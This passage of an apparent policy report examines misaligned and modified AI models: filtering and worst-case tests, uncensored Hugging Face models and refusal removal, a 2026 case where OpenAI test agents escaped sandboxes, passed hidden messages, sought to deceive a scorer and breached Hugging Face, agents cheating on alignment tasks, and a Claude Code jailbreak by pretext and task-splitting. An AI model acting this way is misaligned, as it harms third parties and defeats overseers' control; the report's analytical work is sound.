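Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. Removing text about a whole scientific field seems to work, but removing toxic text doesn't reliably make a model harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being abusive, or willing to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge. Writing a convincing message from a fake bank, for example, takes only ordinary writing skill, so a developer has no specific text to remove. Hacking is also hard to filter out, because the skills overlap heavily with those of legitimate programmers and defenders.

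Results also depend on how thoroughly the developer filters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for weapons-related text and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. This would be expected if a model can learn a fact from 500 documents nearly as well as from 1,000. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than trying to remove it all, so this result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues', but it shows that a developer can truthfully claim to have filtered its data and achieve very little.

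It is uncertain whether filtering will work for the largest models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and finds that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. It also warns that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. Filtering also protects the public only against models whose developers use it, so if one company publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, attackers can start from that one.

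### Testing the worst case before release

A developer who can't make safeguards survive modification can still find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could modify such a model but not train one from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they produced a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

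Removing refusals had a large effect on one test, a set of long-form questions about making biological threats. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline. A regulator who tested only the release version would have learned that it refused these questions, but almost nothing about how well it could answer them.

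OpenAI mainly compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and beat it by one point on that one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that ran further tests with OpenAI, found that the modified model was about equal to o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

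Training gpt-oss to hack helped little. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could break through a simulated computer network without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

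According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers accepted that even the modified model fell short of "High". The company also argued that other open models were already about as capable in biology, so releasing this one added little.

This is the right sort of test because it examines the model an attacker would have, but it gives only a lower limit on the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools simple, and that a real attacker might restore some of the filtered documents. Attack methods will also improve while the weights stay available. Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in the comparison with other open models. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last one, a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even though each increase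 looks small.

Few developers seem to run even these tests before release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so. Testing can prevent harm only if the developer or a regulator is willing to withhold a model that fails.

### Modification that goes wrong by itself

In the experiments so far, someone wanted the model to become more dangerous, but fine-tuning can also produce misalignment that nobody intended. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update describes it as part of a wider finding that fine-tuning a model for one harmful purpose can make it behave harmfully in unrelated contexts.

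The training task was bad but narrow, and the advice was not part of it. A criminal who trains a model to produce faulty code might therefore get a system that is also hostile in ways he has no use for. A company could conceivably get a milder version of this from carelessly chosen data. The experiment shows that bad behavior can spread beyond the training task, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory, where people fine-tune models on all sorts of material.

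Safeguards can also be lost by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can erode a model's safety training. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records may end up with one that refuses less than the original. So even if no threat actor ever modified an open-weight model, some modified copies would probably be misaligned. This supports the weakest claim of inevitability, that some misaligned systems will exist, but it is little evidence of how capable they will be.

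### When the developer wants the model fixed

The most encouraging experiment tested whether AI agents could help developers who want to remove misalignment. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) assigned agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and exploiting loopholes in a task. Working in teams of five for up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on one chip. A monitor rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

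For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five tests. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, which discouraged methods that fixed one test and neglected the others.

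For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations. However, mitigating a fault did not necessarily eliminate it. In side experiments on flattery, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

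Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were still far cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

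A smaller trial, closer to commercial practice, used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to prepare training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on a combined measure of alignment, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

These results count against the idea that misalignment is too hard for developers to reduce, at least for faults they can already measure. The results don't cover faults that nobody has a test for. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people can't easily check, so automated work could look convincing while containing serious mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose measurable faults partly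 for that reason. Even so, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. They add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

None of this constrains a threat actor. Anthropic can apply a better training method to its own model before anyone uses it, but not to a copy on a fraudster's computer. As Concordia AI and Z.AI observe, a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people running it install the fix, and the fraudster wants the behaviour that the fix would remove.

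Someone who wanted to make a model behave worse could probably undo the fix if it came built into the next release. The agents' methods train a finished model, as did the defences that held up so badly against tampering. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Cheap automated research might also help him corrupt a model. And if a later model proved too hard to corrupt, he could keep using the old one.

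## Misaligned systems observed in use

Misaligned systems found outside the laboratory include models that people deliberately modified and systems that became misaligned unintentionally. Thousands of the modified models are available on public websites, where anyone can count them. Unintentional misalignment mostly comes to light when a company investigates its own agents and publishes its findings, so the evidence depends on which companies investigate and how much they disclose.

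### Two censuses of modified language models

Many open-weight models spread through Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. Some users upload "uncensored" models, which refuse far fewer requests than ordinary ones. Two research teams have tried to count these uncensored models.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched the site for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories, each a page holding one upload. GPT-5 then sorted them, rejecting about 30 per cent as false hits and linking 12,360 to the removal of safeguards:

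| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges of several models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

An "original" is a model whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed. A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely so the model can run on an ordinary computer. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong.

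The other census used information about how each model was made. A model's page often omits safeguards but may list the older model and datasets used to build it. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 17,104 models and mapped these relationships as a network. They labelled some of the models and datasets from their descriptions, then trained a program to infer the rest. If an uncensored model is fine-tuned on toxic text, for example, the resulting model is probably uncensored too. The program identified 11,598 uncensored models, of which Hugging Face had flagged 16.5 per cent as violating its content policy.

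Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 sampled models and judged all 84 to be uncensored. These models still refused about 30% of the requests, compared with about 75% for ordinary models with safeguards.

The two totals are similar, but they count different things, so the gap between them does not show growth since 2025. 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards someone had removed. Lin and colleagues counted any model that lacked adequate safeguards, including some that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation. Their collection also goes back to 2022, and 10a Labs included datasets as well as models. Most entries in both censuses are compressed copies. 10a Labs' count of 3,471 originals is the better starting point for estimating the number of altered models, though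 it counts uploads and may include the same weights more than once.

These models became much easier to produce in November 2025, when a free program called Heretic reduced the job to a single typed command. Removing a model's refusals had previously required some knowledge of how neural networks work inside. Heretic automates *abliteration*, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it without further training. According to 10a Labs, the number of original uncensored models published per month rose from about 89 before Heretic to about 338 afterwards. Experiments had already shown that safeguards are easy to remove, and the censuses show that many people do remove them.

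### Why deleting a model leaves copies behind

Hugging Face can delete a repository, but by then other people have usually copied it. The originals in 10a Labs' census had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, and only 24 per cent of the people who made originals also redistributed models. Many copies also end up on Ollama, a separate service that lets users install a model with one command. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on other hosting platforms as well, including 1,670 on the Chinese site ModelScope. To remove every hosted copy of a model, several companies in several countries would have to find them all, and they still couldn't reach the copies on private computers.

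The Hugging Face account Triangle104 had published 936 compressed copies of models when 10a Labs collected its data. The account and its models later disappeared from the site, but 10a Labs reports that copies continue to circulate.

Redistribution, however, is more concentrated than production. At least 1,055 accounts had made original uncensored models, but three accounts were responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies. Acting against those three would affect far more of the supply than pursuing a thousand producers. The effect might not last, since compression is largely automatic and others could take over.

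Even a temporary obstacle might reduce casual use, because people seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. 10a Labs found that new applications using uncensored models began to multiply in mid-2025, as Ollama matured. That was months before Heretic increased the supply of such models.

### What people do with modified models

Download counts are a poor measure of harm. The models in Lin and colleagues' census averaged 15,461 downloads, but the paper's figures imply that ten models accounted for almost half the total. Mistral-7B-v0.1 alone had nearly 20 million. A student, a company building a translation tool and an automated test can all add to that number. A fraudster might download a model once and use it for years, or get it from another site and not be counted at all.

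Applications built on the models are somewhat better evidence. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. The researchers classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent.

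Lin and colleagues got a very different result when two security professionals reviewed 229 such applications on GitHub. The reviewers thought most had benign purposes and classed only 14, about 6 per cent, as malicious, all of them for sexual or otherwise explicit role-play and storytelling. The two teams used different samples and definitions, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how much misuse there is. A malicious program on GitHub may also have no users, or none who has harmed anybody.

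Paid services are clearer evidence of demand. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to uncensored open models, and found that 37 offered explicit role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month. It had reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse, which it later began to remove. Lin and colleagues also examined 16,106 listings from three criminal forums and found only 32 that concerned uncensored models, although some of these explained how to build a private substitute for the chatbots that criminals sell each other. The search relied on the names of known models, so it would have missed sellers who didn't name theirs.

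Modified image models lead to serious harm much more directly than modified language models do. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing random noise, have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material. Producing these images is already an abuse of the technology, whereas a hacking model does damage only if somebody uses it successfully. Neither census measured this problem, because both were about language models, and restricting the most capable language models would do little about it.

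### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. The agents were models that OpenAI had given long tasks and the ability to run commands on a computer. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with the ExploitGym test. In each task, an agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag.

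Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its public products to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, from which agents could install software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had begun leaving notes for each other there in May, during training, and had also found a way to reach the internet through it. Their heavy use of Artifactory crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents started a new message board by writing messages in the names of folders.

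Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But some had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their recorded reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and for records of earlier tests that might reveal how it worked, and that search led them to Hugging Face.

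On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose secrets when they processed it. Other agents did the same, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on the company's machines. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents eventually ran code on 41 server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and stole various credentials.

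Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network three days later, traced the attack to its agents and disclosed this on 21 July. The agents had gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had obtained their flags.

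There is no sign that a malicious person or group was behind the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. A few declined, including one that described the break-in as "clearly unethical".

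### Whether the tests were to blame

The attack might reveal more about a badly designed test than about the models. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. An estimate of the danger to ordinary customers based on the July attack alone would probably be too high.

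The impossible tasks explain why so many agents were stuck, but they don't fully explain the attack. A contractor given an impossible job could say so instead of breaking into another company's offices. OpenAI lists misalignment among the causes. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and grading code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Even if a better test would have avoided the attack, the agents were unintentionally misaligned, because they did things that their operator had not intended and had tried to prevent.

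The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and confined it to the week of the attack. The researchers did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the enormous record. Wijk called its analysis "very credulous" about the agents' explanations. The facts of the break-in are well supported by several sources, but the agents' reasons are less certain.

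Anthropic and Meta have also reported misbehaviour by their agents, in smaller cases than OpenAI's, according to The Indian Express. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's cases included agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. In May 2026 METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, including by inventing results and covering their tracks. Without the number of tasks those agents performed, the 44 cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

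### Espionage with a closed model

Attackers can misuse a model without modifying it or having its weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. In November Anthropic described the campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

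The operators got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm that was testing its clients' defences, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. These mistakes hindered the operators, who had to check its results.

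Anthropic was able to notice the activity, ban the accounts and warn the targets only because the model's weights were closed, though keeping them closed did not prevent this campaign. The group had a state behind it, yet it used a commercial service whose owner could watch what it was doing. It may have found the open models of the time less capable, but Anthropic's account, the main source for the campaign, can't establish the group's reasons.

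### Which claims of inevitability the cases support

The weakest claim of inevitability is settled for both accidental and deliberate misalignment. The stronger claim, about highly capable systems, is also settled for accidental misalignment, at least by 2026 standards of capability. OpenAI described the research model behind the July attack as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its agents found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems.

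The evidence is weaker for highly capable systems in the hands of threat actors. In 10a Labs' census, 41 per cent of the entries had between 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Models of this size suit home computers and are well below the frontier. GTG-1002 used a frontier model, but only until Anthropic closed its accounts. Whether threat actors will control models of that quality depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

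None of these cases was a catastrophe, so they do not settle the strongest claim, and the fact that they happened does not prove that they were inevitable. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

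## Measurements of how fast AI capability spreads

Threat actors can get a highly capable model by training one or by obtaining one that somebody else trained. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, and several researchers have tried to measure how fast. How soon threat actors can obtain somebody else's model depends on when a developer publishes comparable weights or someone steals them. Prevention is meant to slow both routes, so its value depends on how long each takes now and how much longer it could be made to take.

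### Why the leaders stay ahead while others catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, relate training spending to model performance in two steps. Chip prices determine how many operations, f_h(i), a developer can buy with an amount of money, i. The quality of the training methods then determines how well a model trained with those operations performs, so performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)).

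The computation that machine learning chips provide per dollar has roughly doubled every two years. Methods improved faster, at least for recognising images, where the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two results of this. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance, which helps the richest developers too and lets them reach new capabilities first.

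Suppose a leading company, a smaller firm and an individual each keep their training budget constant. At first, none of them can train a model with a certain dangerous capability. As training becomes more efficient, the leading company can do it first, then the smaller firm, and eventually the individual. By then, the leading company's models can do much more.

The leaders might be able to protect people by using their advantage for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work everywhere, since even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The advantage also shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped little since.

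In practice, the leaders' budgets grow. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023. Leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Both changes widen the gap for anyone who has to train their own model, but not for anyone who can download one.

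### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls about threefold a year. The paper covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first and largest stage of training. It starts from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learned from. It then assumes that the same size and amount of data count for more each year, and finds the rate of improvement that best fits the models' recorded errors. A later calculation with updated data put the 95 per cent confidence interval at 1.5 to 64 times a year.

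If methods improve threefold a year and chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Pilz and colleagues give, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year. Over five years, the cost would fall roughly a thousandfold, which matches the projection Kembery cites. If methods improve sixfold a year, the same fall would take a little over three years.

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Models soon get near-perfect scores on most tests, so no single test can measure progress over many years. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and fitted one equation to them all:

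predicted score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they have no test in common.

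Ho and colleagues then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F, so that C = k log F + b. Here k is how much capability rises with log F, and b represents the quality of methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

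This estimate is much less precise than it looks, because k depends on only 12 models. The first two Llama generations imply rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. When they also allow for statistical error, Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of these estimates. Its author, Scher, also co-wrote the "off switch" proposal. He measured how fast the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, counting reductions achieved by any means, including learning from the model that got there first. For each level on an index of ten tests, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The median result across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. An average weighted toward levels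 with better data was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

The results for individual levels ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of almost 30,000 a year, which a commenter on the post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The method can be badly wrong if the first model to reach a level used compute wastefully. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with roughly a tenth of the compute, though training methods had not improved tenfold in a week. Newer models may also have had more practice on the kinds of questions in the index, and many of them make up for lighter training by computing for longer when they answer.

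Even so, the true rate of catching up is probably well above threefold a year. Scher compared two of Alibaba's open-weight models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one was more capable and used about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction a year. The critical commenter agreed that threefold was too low and expected Scher's measure to show about a 13-fold reduction over the following year. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

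*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that agree on 3- to 4-fold a year. Their agreement is weak evidence about training, because one is a guess by Amodei and another concerns the cost of running models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by someone who had helped produce the threefold estimate, now gives a guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

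The catch-up rate is the more relevant one for threat actors, because they can learn from existing models. A rate between 6 and 20 seems a fair central guess, though the evidence doesn't rule out 3 or 60.

### How long a cap on compute would hold

Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26. The compute needed for that capability has to fall by a factor of 100 before anyone can reach it within the cap. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes log 100 ÷ log r years. The last column of the table gives the time until it falls by another factor of 100.

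| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed halves every | From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 times | 3.0 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A well-run training job gets roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second from a leading data-centre chip of 2023. In a month at that rate, about a hundred thousand chips could do 10^26 operations, a thousand could do 10^24, and ten could do 10^22.

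Once the compute needed for a capability falls below the cap, a regulator who wants to continue restricting it has to keep lowering the cap. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the cap has to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 in 2.6 years, and the regulator will then be policing people with ten chips. A fixed cap therefore delays access only for a limited time, and lowering it requires increasingly intrusive enforcement.

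The calculation assumes that methods improve at the same rate for small training runs as for large ones, which may be wrong. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at a scale of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements mainly help large runs, they help less under a low cap, and the true delays are longer than those in the table. But these experiments were tiny, and the claim about modern models depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. According to the essay, models also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits better with improvements in data.

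Another assumption is that research continues at its present pace. A worldwide cap would stop the large experiments that show which ideas work at scale, which might slow progress, but it would also push talented people towards improving small models. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, since nobody has imposed such a cap.

The delay also depends on whether the 10^26 model exists when the cap begins. If it does and people can use it, they can train small models on its answers. If the cap begins before anybody has built such a model, small developers have no such answers to train on, and the delay should be longer. This is a reason to act before a capability appears.

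### How far open-weight models trail

Most threat actors don't need to train a large model if someone else publishes one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests using Ho and colleagues' method. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Scores for single models are quite uncertain (about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6), so the average is more reliable than any one comparison. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

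A four-month lag means that open models now match the best closed models of four months ago, not that they will match today's best closed model in four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that on another index in June, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51. That matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

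General indices may also overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from how testers run the private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and some of those companies may run them badly.

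Hacking ability is more relevant here than a general average. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It tested models on specific hacking tasks and simulated computer networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

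Later results don't show the gap continuing to close. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's next model was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the organisation's findings, includes an October 2026 estimate that the gap in hacking is six to seven months, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It puts the gap at about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

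A model that trails by half a year can still do damage. For another October report, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A fix shows a knowledgeable reader where the flaw was. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

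The lag depends on companies' decisions as well as on technology. The leading open models for which Epoch AI has compute estimates each took about 4 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of its speculative figure for GPT-5. On the assumption used above, that requires 4,000 to 6,000 chips for a month, which is feasible for a well-funded company but for hardly any criminal. Nearly all of the recent leading open models come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If those companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow sharply even if training methods kept improving at the same rate.

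Once weights are public, small models bring similar abilities to ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance frontier models had reached a year or less earlier. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of open language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three-quarters of the downloads it tracked, though automated systems inflate the counts, especially for small models.

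### Theft, copying and scattered training

Stealing the weights of a closed model avoids the cost of training and the wait for an open equivalent. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a small external drive. Running such a model still takes expensive chips, though far fewer than training it. The stolen copy also falls behind as the developer improves the original.

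There is little evidence on how often theft happens. No case had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, but that is weak evidence that none had occurred, because a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet and the company might not notice. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that intruders can get into an AI company and take private code, but not that they could have taken a frontier model from a developer that guards its weights more carefully.

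Distillation requires only access to the teacher model's answers, and it can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. However, a model trained this way may learn little about subjects the teacher refuses to discuss. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking.

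Companies can obstruct distillation by closing suspicious accounts or limiting who can use their best models. They can't stop it completely while selling their models' answers to the public, because a customer collecting training data may look much like any other heavy user. Stopping it also wouldn't remove all the competitive pressure from trailing companies, which have capable researchers and better methods of their own.

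Training across many sites is one of the developments that Kembery thinks could undermine controls on compute. If a developer could spread the work of a large data centre over dozens of ordinary buildings, inspectors would have much more trouble finding it.

The obstacle is communication between sites, as it would be for Howard's volunteers with their home computers. If each site holds a copy of a model with 100 billion weights and sends an update of two bytes per weight, the update is 200 gigabytes and takes about four and a half hours to send at 100 megabits a second. Machines in a single data centre exchange such updates many times an hour over much faster links. Methods that reduce this traffic help, and sites with good connections lose less time than homes do. But the more a project relies on well-connected sites with hundreds of chips each, the more it resembles a set of small data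 centres that someone has to buy, power and staff.

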